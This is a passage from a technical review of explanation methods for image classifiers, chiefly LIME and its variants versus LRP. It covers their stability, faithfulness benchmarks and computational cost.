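Fixing the random seed is the easiest way to make LIME return the same map on every run, since every run then uses the same masks. But it does not reduce the sampling error, because LIME's coefficients converge to their limit only as the number of masks grows, as Garreau and Mardaoui showed. It also hides that error from the user, who could otherwise see it in the differences between runs.

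A LIME map can be stable, in that repeated runs agree, without being correct. Even the map that LIME approaches as it takes more samples can mislead if the regions or the replacement image are poorly suited to the classifier. Researchers have tried to fix almost every step of LIME, and some of their changes make repeated runs agree more without making the maps more faithful.

### Sampling until the ranking settles

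Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, choose the number of masks separately for each explanation. Like the lasso in the 2016 paper, their method adds features to the surrogate one at a time, starting with the feature most correlated with the classifier's output. At each step, S-LIME tests whether the top two candidates would probably keep their order in a fresh sample:

c₁ − c₂ > Z · √(2s² / n)

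c₁ and c₂ measure how strongly each candidate is related to what the surrogate has not yet explained, s² is the variance of the difference for a single sample, and n is the number of samples. Z depends on the chosen significance level and is 1.645 at 5%. If the gap between c₁ and c₂ is 0.8 times the square root, S-LIME multiplies n by (1.645/0.8)², which turns 1,000 samples into about 4,200, and starts again. No number of samples can separate two features that matter equally, so the user also sets a maximum n.

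Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on tables of numbers, not images. For one breast cancer record, the average overlap (Jaccard coefficient) between the top five features of different runs rose from 0.59 with LIME to 0.85 with S-LIME. For two hospital records with 600 features each, it rose from 0.26 to 1.0 and from 0.18 to 0.78. S-LIME only brings LIME closer to the explanation it would give with unlimited samples, so it cannot correct that explanation if it is misleading.

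### Moving the weights into the sampling

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) blame the instability on the kernel. In their version of LIME, a mask that hides h superpixels has a weight of exp(−h/σ²). With a width σ of 0.25, hiding one superpixel reduces the weight to about a ten-millionth, and hiding 10 out of 20 reduces it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. The ridge penalty then outweighs the data and pushes the coefficients towards zero.

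Their remedy, GLIME-Binomial, stops drawing masks that the kernel would ignore. It shows each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and gives every mask the same weight. The limit is the same as for LIME with their kernel. For an image with 40 superpixels, the two formulas give:

| Width σ | LIME's weight for a mask that hides 20 | Average number hidden by GLIME-Binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10⁻¹³⁹ | 0.0000045 |
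| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.000000002 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 19.6 |

Tan and colleagues compared the top 20 superpixels across ten random seeds for each of 100 ImageNet photographs. At a width of 0.25, LIME's lists overlapped by only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 masks, while GLIME-Binomial was stable with 200 to 400 masks.

The first row of the table makes this result hard to interpret. At that width, a GLIME-Binomial run of 400 masks would almost certainly hide nothing. If the experiment followed the printed formula, the classifier received the unmasked photograph 400 times, every superpixel got the same coefficient, and the runs agreed because they contained no information.

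The diagnosis also doesn't fit the original library, which applies its width of 0.25 to cosine distance and gives a half-hidden image a weight of 0.50. That is close to the setting in the last row, where Tan and colleagues found that the weights and the penalty had little effect on stability. Near-zero weights are mainly a problem for software that combines a narrow width with Euclidean distance, although GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer masks than LIME in the last row's setting.

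Tan and colleagues also prove that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME, but their proof compares only upper bounds on the number of masks each method needs. Their bound for LIME includes the factor 2^(8d), where d is the number of superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui's bound for LIME without the ridge penalty has no such factor.

Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of hiding regions, so it needs no replacement image. It was also stable with 200 to 400 samples. But its coefficients describe how the score responds to small changes in the image, much as SmoothGrad does, rather than how the score changes when a region is hidden.

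Tan and colleagues report that GLIME had a higher R² than LIME and was rated higher by groups of ten people. On a five-point scale, GLIME scored 3.37 against LIME's 2.96 for correct predictions, and 3.42 against 2.33 for incorrect ones. Neither R² nor the ratings show whether the ranking of regions is faithful, so a deletion test would still be needed.

### Averaging with prior knowledge

BayLIME combines LIME's estimate with a prior, which is a guess about each region's importance made before any sampling. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, show that in the simplest case, with a single feature, the result is a weighted average:

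coefficient = s · prior + (1 − s) · LIME's estimate, where s = λ / (λ + αwn)

λ measures confidence in the prior, α is higher when the classifier's outputs are less noisy around the linear fit, w is the kernel weight, and n is the number of samples. If λ/α is 200, w is 1 and n is 100, the prior gets two thirds of the weight.

Suppose the true coefficient is 0.4, two LIME runs give 0.3 and 0.5, and the prior is 0.1. BayLIME turns the two estimates into 0.17 and 0.23. The gap between the runs shrinks from 0.20 to 0.07, but both estimates are further from the true value. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

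The BayLIME paper measured stability with Kendall's W, which is 0 if repeated rankings don't agree at all and 1 if they agree completely. Informative priors raised W, especially with fewer than 200 samples, and made the coefficients less sensitive to the kernel width. Without prior knowledge, BayLIME was indistinguishable from LIME. The extra stability came from the prior, which is the same in every run.

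Zhao and colleagues also tested faithfulness, using deletion and insertion. BayLIME with Grad-CAM maps as priors did better than LIME, Grad-CAM or SHAP (a related method based on Shapley values) when it used about 100 to 400 masks. Its advantage over LIME faded as the number of masks grew. Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals, so this version, unlike LIME, cannot explain a model whose internals are private.

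The other test used backdoored traffic-sign classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give a chosen answer whenever a small trigger pattern appears. The correct explanation for that answer is therefore known to be the trigger. BayLIME used the output of Neural Cleanse, a program that tries to reconstruct the trigger, as its prior.

| Method | Overlap with the BadNet trigger | Overlap with the TrojanAttack trigger |
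|---|---|---|
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.000 | 0.150 |

BayLIME did best on both, but LIME alone was nearly as good.

### Dropping regions whose sign changes

A superpixel can count for the class in one LIME run and against it in the next. *SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) removes such superpixels from the explanation. It refits the surrogate to 10,000 resampled versions of the same data and estimates how often each superpixel's coefficient is positive. If the sign has any appreciable chance of flipping, SLICE leaves that superpixel visible in every later mask and repeats the check on the rest.

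Most superpixels that fail this check have coefficients near zero, so dropping them usually loses little, but it can remove regions that matter only in combination. For the bicycle classifier that requires both wheels or neither, LIME gives each wheel a coefficient of zero plus noise, so SLICE would probably discard the only two regions that matter.

SLICE also blurs hidden superpixels instead of blacking them out. It tries several blur strengths and keeps the one with the highest adjusted R², a version of R² that penalises extra coefficients. The blurs are slight, with standard deviations between 0.1 and 1 pixel. At 0.3, a neighbouring pixel gets only 0.4% of the central pixel's weight. Almost any smooth function looks linear if its input barely changes, so a high R² may only mean that the blur hid almost nothing.

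Bora and colleagues explained 100 photographs with two networks, 20 times each. They scored consistency from 0 to 1, combining the stability of the signs with that of the ranking. The supplement to *SLICE* gives the median improvements:

| Full SLICE compared with | Improvement in consistency |
|---|---|
| LIME | 0.60 to 0.76 |
| BayLIME with a Grad-CAM prior | 0.48 to 0.67 |
| SLICE without the blur | 0.51 to 0.56 |
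| SLICE without dropping superpixels | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Most of the gain came from the blur. On ResNet-50, dropping superpixels added only 0.01 to 0.02. SLICE is therefore stable largely because it measures the effect of blurring a region slightly, which is not what LIME measures.

SLICE improved faithfulness much less than consistency. On the standard tests, the median gain over LIME was 0.005 to 0.01 for deletion and 0.002 to 0.008 for insertion. SLICE scored better on most images, so the gain is probably real. Bora and colleagues also report higher AOPC scores for SLICE, but that test removed regions with SLICE's own blur, while their version of LIME had learned its coefficients from black patches.

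### Regions that match objects

*DSEG-LIME* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaces quickshift with Segment Anything, a neural network trained to outline objects in images. The regions it outlines can overlap, so DSEG-LIME arranges them in a tree, for example with a person above their clothes. It starts with the largest regions, and the user can then split the most important ones into parts. This should help with classifiers that recognise an object only as a whole, because LIME's coefficients shrink when the segmentation splits an object into several pieces.

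Knab and colleagues compared their segmentation method, DSEG, with four conventional ones on 50 selected photographs, using 256 masks and about 16 regions per image. They combined each segmentation with LIME, S-LIME, GLIME and BayLIME without an informative prior. Over eight runs, the average standard deviation of the coefficients was between 0.010 and 0.012 for every combination. With so few regions, neither the segmentation nor the variant of LIME made much difference to stability.

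The faithfulness results were mixed. When S-LIME, GLIME or BayLIME used DSEG, removing the highlighted regions changed the classifier's answer for 33 of the 50 photographs, compared with 17 to 23 for the other segmentations. But when Knab and colleagues kept only the regions highlighted by plain LIME, the answer stayed the same for 36 photographs with DSEG, 37 with SLIC and 38 with watershed. In a separate study, 87 people gave DSEG-LIME's maps an average of 4.16 out of 5, against 3.25 for the runner-up. This shows that people prefer maps made of whole objects, but a classifier may not use whole objects.

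DSEG-LIME also removes regions smaller than 500 pixels and merges the gaps into neighbouring regions. A mark of 20 by 20 pixels that decided the classification would be merged into its surroundings, much as the small identification codes on scanned documents were with ordinary superpixels. Knab and colleagues warn that DSEG-LIME may do worse than traditional segmentation where finding meaningful regions takes specialist knowledge.

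LIMEcraft, from Hryniewska and colleagues, lets users draw the regions themselves. A doctor could separate two organs that an algorithm would merge, or isolate a suspicious mark. The masks are still random, though, and two users may draw different regions and get different maps. LIMEcraft is most useful for testing a suspicion the user already has.

### Choosing masks by a fixed rule

*MindfulLIME* (Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar, 2025) removes the randomness altogether. It first hides each superpixel on its own, then adds neighbouring superpixels step by step. It keeps a mask only if the class probability stays above a threshold, on the theory that low confidence indicates an unrealistic image. The thresholds come from the classifier's average confidence on correctly labelled X-rays and range from 0.16 for one lung condition to 0.79 for another.

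MindfulLIME was 100% stable over ten runs on each of 200 chest X-rays, because the same image, regions and classifier always produce the same masks. Its maps were also closer than LIME's to the boxes radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. This comparison tests plausibility, but Rahimiaghdam and Alemdar did not test whether the highlighted regions drove the classifier's output.

The rule for discarding masks could even exclude the most important evidence. For the classifier that detects a bicycle only if both wheels are visible, hiding either wheel lowers the score to 0, so MindfulLIME rejects both masks and, by the published algorithm, never hides those wheels again. The surrogate then has no data on what happens without them, so it can't attribute the score to the wheels and will fail in the same way every time.

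A different problem arises when either wheel alone is enough for the classifier. If the wheels don't touch, a search limited to neighbouring pairs never hides both, so the score never changes. MindfulLIME would therefore give both wheels a coefficient of zero, whereas LIME's random masks would give each about ½.

### Filling the gaps with realistic content

Classifiers are trained on ordinary images, which don't contain flat patches, so the patches, rather than the missing content, may cause a low score. MindfulLIME is designed to discard unrealistic images. LIME-G, introduced in 2019, is designed to avoid creating them by using an inpainting network, which fills a gap with content that fits the surroundings.

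In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) update this idea with LaMa, a newer inpainting network. Their method, LILI, also enlarges each hidden region by a few pixels. Superpixels often miss the edge of an object, and the pixels left visible there can be enough for LaMa to redraw the object. In a photograph of rose hips, LaMa restored the hidden fruit until the mask was enlarged by eight pixels. The fruit then disappeared, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply.

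In another example, Lindl and colleagues tried eight ways of choosing a flat replacement colour for a photograph of a plaster. LIME did not rank the plaster first with any of them, but LILI did.

They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two sets of images. Lower values mean the sets are more alike. They measured agreement between ten runs on each of 100 photographs by computing Kendall's W for the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients.

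| Method | Replacement | Distance from real photographs | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Mean colour | 30.5 | 0.889 |
| LILI | LaMa inpainting | 6.7 | 0.852 |
| LIME-G | Older inpainting network | 56.5 | 0.723 |

LILI's images were the most realistic, but plain LIME's explanations were slightly more consistent. Lindl and colleagues suggest that this is because LIME always replaces a given superpixel with the same colour, whereas an inpainting network fills it according to what else is visible. The same superpixel therefore gets different content in different masks, and a linear surrogate can only treat the difference as noise. The enlarged masks also overlap, so hiding one superpixel alters part of its neighbours.

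In the 2019 tests, generated content was more consistent than grey patches on average. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2026 result, because that comparison used the mean colour, which often leaves the picture recognisable. The high W for LIME also shows that its default settings can be fairly repeatable for the most important regions, although an average over 100 photographs is weak evidence about any one map.

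LIME-G's images were further from real photographs than LIME's patches were, which undermines the main argument for using it. But this distance is an imperfect guide to realism, because Lindl and colleagues compared the altered images with the photographs they came from. A network that restored every hidden object would therefore score very well. LaMa can do this when the mask is too tight, as it did with the rose hips.

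They also tested explanation quality by cropping each photograph to a rectangle around the highlighted regions and classifying the crop. The score is log(area) − log(probability), where area is the crop's share of the image, and lower is better. A crop that covers 20% of the image and gets a probability of 0.9 scores −1.50. LILI averaged −1.82 at its best setting, LIME-G −1.74 and LIME −1.63. At equal probability, LILI's score corresponds to a crop about 17% smaller than LIME's. The test shows that LILI found compact regions that were enough for the classifier, but it doesn't show that removing them would change the answer.

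### Tests of faithfulness and new settings

Each repair also gives the user more choices to make:

| Repair | Test of faithfulness | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| S-LIME | None on images | Initial number of masks, significance level, cap |
| GLIME | R² on altered images | Sampling distribution and its width |
| BayLIME | Deletion, insertion and known triggers | Prior, confidence in it, noise level |
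| SLICE | Deletion and insertion | Range of blurs, sign threshold, number of rounds |
| DSEG-LIME | Removing or keeping only the highlighted regions | Segmentation model, smallest region, depth of the tree |
| MindfulLIME | None | Probability thresholds, search depth |
| LILI | Classifying a crop | Inpainting network, extra pixels around each mask |

Two users of the same repair can therefore get repeatable maps that differ from each other, because they chose different priors, thresholds or blurs. Rerunning the method with the same settings will not reveal this. They would have to vary the settings, or try the method on a classifier whose decisive region they already know, as Zhao and colleagues did with the backdoor triggers.

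## How do the two methods score when used as baselines?

Researchers who propose a new explanation method usually compare it with established baselines, and LRP and LIME are common choices. Together they cover white-box and black-box methods, and LIME is easy to include because it runs on any classifier. Plain LIME is the obvious baseline for a modified version such as GLIME or LILI, because any difference in scores should come from the modification.

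LRP and LIME work as baselines only if readers know which version the researchers ran. For LRP, readers need each layer's rule and constants. For LIME, they need the segmentation method, the number of masks and the random seed, preferably with results for several seeds. These choices can decide the comparison. In Pihlgren and Främling's tests, a new method that scored 15% would have beaten LIME with 50 masks but lost to LIME with 400.

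### What papers leave out

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, finds no accepted standard for evaluating them. Researchers often can't compare a new variant with earlier ones because code is missing. The survey also finds that researchers tend to choose measures that confirm the advantage they claim.

Lindl and colleagues compared LILI with LIME at its default settings, which lets readers reconstruct most of the procedure. But they tried four amounts of mask enlargement for LILI and only one setting for LIME. The extra settings did not decide the result, because even LILI's worst average on the cropping test, −1.69, was better than LIME's −1.63. Their stability test used the same superpixels in all ten runs, so LIME's high agreement between runs does not account for variation in the segmentation.

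Other papers use a substitute for LRP. Bansal and colleagues studied seven attribution methods, including LIME, and used gradient × input to represent the LRP family, citing the result of Ancona and colleagues. This substitution is reasonable for the basic LRP rule in a ReLU network, but much less so for composite rules or the α = 1, β = 0 rule, which people are more likely to use on a deep network.

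### Thirteen methods on eight classifiers

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compares 13 attribution methods, including LIME and a form of LRP. It has the same first author as HiLRP. The methods were tested on eight pretrained classifiers: the convolutional ResNet-50, the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16, and six hierarchical or hybrid transformers. Each method explained the classifier's top prediction for 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

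In the pointing game, a point counted as a hit if it fell inside a box around the object. The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored about 0.61. LIME scored 0.94 on ResNet-50, where five of the other ten methods did better, and 0.87 on ViT-B/16, where only Grad-CAM did better. LIME's lowest score on any of the eight classifiers was 0.80, which was higher than the lowest score of any other method that ran on all eight. Grad-CAM fell to 0.55 on one of them.

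LIME scored badly on max-sensitivity, which measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. Its score was 1.31 on ResNet-50, the worst of the 11 methods, and 1.68 on ViT-B/16, where five methods were worse. It was the least steady method on five of the eight classifiers, and it was clearly less steady than RISE, the steadiest method, in a statistical test across all eight.

Some of this may come from LIME's randomness. Nishankar and colleagues list SmoothGrad, VarGrad (which uses the variance of noisy gradients) and RISE as methods that ran with a fixed seed, but do not mention LIME. If LIME drew new masks for each altered image, its map would have changed even without the alteration. Running LIME several times on the unaltered image would show how much its map varies by chance.

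AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16, because its published rules do not cover the attention used in the other transformers. The table shows both methods on that model. The two faithfulness measures compare attributions with changes in the classifier's output.

| Measure on ViT-B/16 | LIME | AttnLRP | Best of the 13 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93, Grad-CAM |
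| Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | 1.68 | 0.93 | 0.09, attention rollout |
| Sparseness (higher is more concentrated) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.87, LIME |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | −0.014 | −0.009 | 0.023, Grad-CAM++ |
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | −0.051 | −0.025 | 0.089, RISE |

AttnLRP was much steadier than LIME and nearly as good at locating the object. LIME's lead in sparseness means little, since a map made of a few large superpixels looks concentrated whatever the classifier does.

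### How far to trust these scores

The benchmark has no LRP result even for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, although LRP was developed before vision transformers existed. The version of LRP in Captum, a widely used library, did not support at least one layer in every classifier. Sixt and colleagues had run LRP on ResNet-50 years earlier, so the obstacle was the software. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether LRP would have scored higher than LIME's 0.94. The paper doesn't state which segmentation method or how many masks were used for LIME, although Nishankar and colleagues promise to release their configuration files. All the reported results come from a single seed.

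They also replaced every attribution with its absolute value before scoring the maps. Suppose the strongest evidence for a class has a relevance of 3 and lies on the object, and the strongest evidence against it has a relevance of −4 and lies in the background. In absolute value, the brightest point is in the background, and the pointing game counts a miss. The change affects both LRP and LIME, since both can give negative values.

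The large boxes make the pointing game lenient. A stricter measure is the share of the map's total that falls inside the object's exact outline. A random map would score 0.18. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game but only 0.51 on this measure, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any classifier. Nishankar and colleagues consider this their main measure of localisation, but they calculated it only for gradient methods and the Grad-CAM family, so LIME and AttnLRP have no score.

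The number of images is also uncertain. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues report identical LIME scores for these eight classifiers but say the full comparison used 100 images. The scores suggest a small sample for some classifiers. All 33 pointing scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and the smaller EfficientViT are multiples of 0.02, which is what 50 images would produce and would be extremely unlikely with 1,000.

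LIME scores 0.87 and AttnLRP 0.83. If their hits and misses are independent, this difference is about two and a half times its standard error with 1,000 images, but less than one standard error with 100. The HiLRP paper also reports a lower score for AttnLRP on ViT-B/16, 0.78 instead of 0.83. The safest reading is that both methods point to the object more often than chance, but that it is unclear which scores higher.

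The HiLRP paper uses the extended version of AttnLRP to fill in the AttnLRP scores that the August benchmark left blank. This version beat LIME at the pointing game on five of eight transformers, but on three of those five it lost all the relevance. HiLRP beat LIME on six of the eight, losing on the standard ViT (0.70 to 0.87) and MobileViT-v2 (0.86 to 0.90). A table that listed both AttnLRP and HiLRP as "LRP" would hide most of what determined these results.

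### Why the faithfulness scores were near zero

Faithfulness correlation should be the most relevant measure, since it tests a map against the classifier rather than against the object. The software changes a random set of pixels, adds up their attributions and records how far the classifier's score falls. After 20 repetitions, it calculates the correlation between the summed attributions and the drops in score. A faithful map should give a clear positive correlation, because changing pixels with higher attributions should lower the score more.

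In the August benchmark, the average scores for all methods and classifiers were between −0.072 and 0.085. LIME averaged 0.013 on ResNet-50. A statistical test found no evidence that any method was consistently better than the others (p = 0.57).

The test's settings make this unsurprising. Each repetition changed 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and changing a few scattered pixels hardly affects a modern classifier's output. LIME has a further disadvantage because a random selection takes pixels from each superpixel roughly in proportion to its size, so the sum of their attributions varies little between repetitions, leaving little to correlate. Using absolute attributions also makes the predictions worse, because changing pixels that count against the class should raise its score, but their absolute values predict a fall.

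With only 20 repetitions, correlations between two lists of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23. The benchmark's scores for individual images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, almost exactly what chance would produce. The test therefore failed at these settings, and its result is not evidence that LIME or AttnLRP is unfaithful. Nishankar and colleagues also limit their conclusion to this configuration. Achtibat and colleagues had found clear differences on ViT-B/16 when they removed whole patches in order of relevance.

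Scores on the second measure, faithfulness estimate, which hides 448 pixels at a time, varied more. On Swin-B, LIME scored −0.25, the lowest of the 11 methods, and the plain gradient scored 0.16, the highest. In the pointing game, LIME scored higher than the gradient, 0.86 to 0.62, and a random point would get about 0.62. The overall differences in faithfulness estimate just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of measures tested, so they don't show which method is more faithful.

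### Benchmarks with a known answer

With computer-generated images, researchers can know, or at least measure, what a classifier should have relied on. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used a network that answers questions about scenes with three to ten coloured shapes. A typical question asks what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The answer depends on that one object, so most of the relevance should fall on it. The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 such questions correctly.

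In a test by Arras and colleagues, LRP put 0.85 of its relevance on the right object, compared with 0.71 for integrated gradients and 0.43 for gradient × input. The objects were small, so a map that spread relevance evenly would have scored about 0.03. They left out LIME because they focused on methods that give the same map every time.

LRP's success depended on the rule. The best version used α = 1, β = 0 in the hidden layers and the zᴮ rule for the pixels. Using the ε rule in the last three layers gave equal or slightly worse results, and using it in every layer gave very poor ones. Arras and colleagues tried several versions of most methods and reported the best, but acknowledged that ordinary users can't do this because they have no ground truth to compare against. Integrated gradients gained even more from this selection, scoring 0.71 instead of the 0.27 it would have scored with a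 black reference image.

They also tried ten ways of combining the three colour channels into one map. The best one for LRP squared the relevances, which gives more weight to the strongest pixels. If the target has a relevance of 3 and the rest of the image has 1, the target's share is 75% before squaring and 90% afterwards. The 0.85 is therefore a share of the squared relevance rather than the original relevance, although the other methods could use squaring too.

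Even in this test, explanations are scored on the assumption that the network used the right object. In one case, the network answered "brown" when asked the colour of a yellow ball. LRP and the other methods all highlighted a brown cylinder and scored zero, although the network had probably based its answer on that cylinder. Arras and colleagues therefore excluded wrong answers from the main comparison.

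Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measured what the classifier relied on instead of assuming it. They drew 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To measure how much the beak mattered, for example, they redrew the bird without it and recorded the fall in the class score. The training images included birds with missing parts, so the redrawn images resembled the training data more closely than images with grey patches would.

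Hesse and colleagues scored whether an explanation includes the important parts and leaves out the rest (completeness), ranks the parts correctly (correctness), and highlights the right parts for different classes (contrastivity). They tested Chefer and colleagues' LRP method, which combines relevance with the gradients of the attention weights.

| Score on ViT-B/16 | LIME | Chefer's LRP | Gradient × input |
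|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Correctness | 0 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Contrastivity | 0 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

LIME's average of 0.30 is the lowest of the eight methods on this classifier, but it includes two zeros that were assigned rather than measured. Hesse and colleagues entered zero for both scores because they treated LIME as a yes-or-no map of important regions, which cannot rank parts. But LIME calculates a coefficient for each superpixel, so they could have tested its ranking. On the correctness scale, a random order scores about 0.5, and zero would mean that LIME always put the parts in exact reverse order. If both zeros were replaced with 0.5, the average would be 0.63.

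The two methods can be compared fairly only on completeness. The classifier's answer stayed the same for 96% of the birds when only the parts that LIME marked remained, and for 92% when only the parts that Chefer's LRP marked remained. Removing the marked parts changed the answer for 96% of the birds with LIME and 89% with Chefer's LRP. LIME was slightly worse at leaving out parts that didn't matter. These differences are small compared with the effect of retraining the transformer, which changed the percentages for keeping and removing marked parts by 10 to 13 points for the two other methods that Hesse and colleagues checked.

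Both benchmarks also show the risk of using gradient × input as a stand-in for LRP. It scored about half as high as the best LRP version on the coloured shapes, and 0.57 against 0.86 on the birds. On ViT-B/16 in the August benchmark, it scored 0.64 at the pointing game, while AttnLRP scored 0.83. A new method that beats gradient × input may therefore not beat any version of LRP that people would choose to use.

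### Why the measures rank methods differently

Object size explains one of the largest contradictions. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 in the pointing game on ResNet-50, tying for first place, but put only 0.09 of its map on the right object in the coloured scenes, the worst result there. Its maps are coarse, which hardly matters when the target is a box covering more than half the photograph, but the average target in the coloured scenes covered less than 3% of the image. When Arras and colleagues looked only at the largest targets, the share of Grad-CAM's brightest pixels that fell on them rose from 0.17 to 0.55, slightly more than for gradient × input. LIME's superpixels are also coarse, so its good pointing scores on photographs may not carry over to small objects.

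A steadier method can also be worse at localisation. Attention rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers, had by far the lowest max-sensitivity on ViT-B/16, but its pointing score of 0.64 was barely above chance. Its maps are nearly flat, so little in them can change. LIME's maps have sharp edges, and a small shift in a superpixel boundary moves a whole block of importance.

The success of α = 1, β = 0 on the coloured shapes seems to conflict with Sixt and colleagues' finding that this rule gives nearly the same map for every class in a deep network. Arras and colleagues suggest that their 12-layer network may be too shallow for the problem to matter. Another possible explanation is that their network combines the question with the image features before its fully connected layers, so the activations there depend on the question. The backward pass can find the right object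 from those activations even if the rule is insensitive to the chosen answer. In an ordinary classifier, the activations are the same whichever class the user asks about, so they don't help the backward pass distinguish between classes.

The same reasoning may apply to guided backpropagation, which did well on the coloured shapes but failed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. A method can find the object that a question refers to without responding to every change in the weights.

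Finally, the ranking depends on the classifier. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing score on each of their eight classifiers and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of classifiers. The correlation averaged 0.35 and was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT. Hesse and colleagues also found that the ranking changed between networks. RISE scored higher than gradient × input on VGG-16 (0.78 to 0.69) but lower on ResNet-50 (0.62 to 0.64). Beating LIME or LRP on one convolutional network is therefore weak evidence that a method would also beat them on a transformer.

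## What does each method cost to run?

Running time affects how many maps researchers can make and how thoroughly they can test them. In the August 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues cut the faithfulness correlation test from the software's usual 100 repetitions to 20, partly because black-box methods such as LIME were so slow. They also left LIME out of their strictest localisation measure because it needed too much computation per image.

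### Counting the passes

LRP needs one forward pass to classify the image and one backward pass to distribute the relevance. During training, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass because it also computes gradients for the weights. LRP doesn't need those gradients, so its backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

Some propagation rules, such as γ and αβ, require more computation because they need extra sums for each neuron. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that LRP's running time depends on the software but was never more than about ten times that of the original computation.

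LIME segments the image once, runs a forward pass for every mask and fits a small regression. With 1,000 masks and 60 superpixels, the regression takes roughly 4 million multiplications, while a single forward pass through ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion. Nearly all of LIME's computation is therefore in the forward passes, unless the classifier is very small.

| Task | LRP | LIME with 1,000 masks |
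|---|---|---|
| One image | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1,000 forward |
| 1,000 images | 1,000 forward, 1,000 backward | 1,000,000 forward |
| 1,000 images, ten seeds | No extra runs needed | 10,000,000 forward |

If forward and backward passes take the same amount of computation, LIME needs 500 times as much as LRP. If LRP's propagation rules made it take ten times as much computation as a forward pass, LIME would still need 100 times as much as LRP.

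The ten seeds in the last row check stability and can also be used to reduce sampling error. Fitting one surrogate to all 10,000 masks for an image cuts that error to about a third of a single run's. A user who only wants to estimate the error can refit the surrogate to resampled versions of a single run's 1,000 results, as SLICE does, with no extra forward passes.

The difference in compute shrinks when the user wants maps for many classes. LRP needs another backward pass for each class, but LIME's forward passes already return scores for every class, so LIME only has to fit another regression for each one. Explaining all 1,000 ImageNet classes for one photograph would take LRP one forward and 1,000 backward passes, about as much work as LIME's 1,000 forward passes.

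### Memory

LRP has to keep each layer's activations in memory for the backward pass, whereas a network that only classifies can discard them once the next layers have used them. In ViT-B/16, the attention weights alone take up about 22 megabytes per image, because each of the 12 layers computes 12 sets of 197 by 197 weights. Doubling the width and height of the image would raise this to about 355 megabytes, since the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tokens.

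Checkpointing saves memory by discarding some of these intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory* (2021) uses it to calculate gradients through attention and reports that this is significantly slower. LRP can also use checkpointing when it runs as a modified gradient calculation.

LIME doesn't need to store activations, so its memory use depends mostly on how many masked images it processes at once. A thousand colour images of 224 by 224 pixels take up about 600 megabytes as 32-bit numbers, but a program can create, classify and discard them in small groups.

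### Measured times

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took around ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception network. The delay came from running the classifier, not from LIME's calculations. On a laptop without a graphics processor (GPU), LIME took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 samples.

Ten years later, Lindl and colleagues measured an average of 4.4 seconds per image for LIME on InceptionV3 with an NVIDIA L40 GPU. That is about 135 times as fast as the earlier figure, although the network and perhaps the number of masks also differed. LIME-G and LILI, which fill the hidden regions with realistic content, took longer, averaging 8.7 to 9.2 seconds and 12.1 to 12.6 seconds respectively.

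Nishankar and colleagues timed both methods on a single unspecified NVIDIA GPU. LIME took 1.49 seconds per explanation, averaged over eight classifiers, and AttnLRP took 0.057 seconds on ViT-B/16. LIME therefore took about 26 times as long, far less than the 500 times estimated from the number of passes.

One likely reason is that a GPU can process many masked images together, whereas a single LRP explanation leaves much of it idle. LIME may also have used fewer than 1,000 masks. Fixed software overhead also affects the timings when a calculation takes only a few hundredths of a second. In the same benchmark, SmoothGrad took 0.021 seconds and the plain gradient 0.032, even though SmoothGrad averages several gradients, so small differences between the fast methods mean little.

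Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, found a larger difference on satellite images of 120 by 120 pixels. With ResNet-18 on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, LRP took 0.38 seconds and LIME took 28.63, or 75 times as long. They don't say whether these times are for one image or a batch. Producing a map of random numbers took 0.04 seconds, which is very slow for one small image, so the times probably cover a batch or include a lot of overhead, and the ratio between the methods is more informative than the seconds.

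Other timings show how much the classifier and the software matter:

- **LIME:** *SSplain* (2025) reports 27.9 seconds for photographs of the retina but only 0.21 seconds for MNIST digits, and notes that the time depends on the size of the model and the method's settings.
- **LRP on photographs and medical scans:** *DeepFaith* (2025) reports between 0.007 and 0.018 seconds per image.
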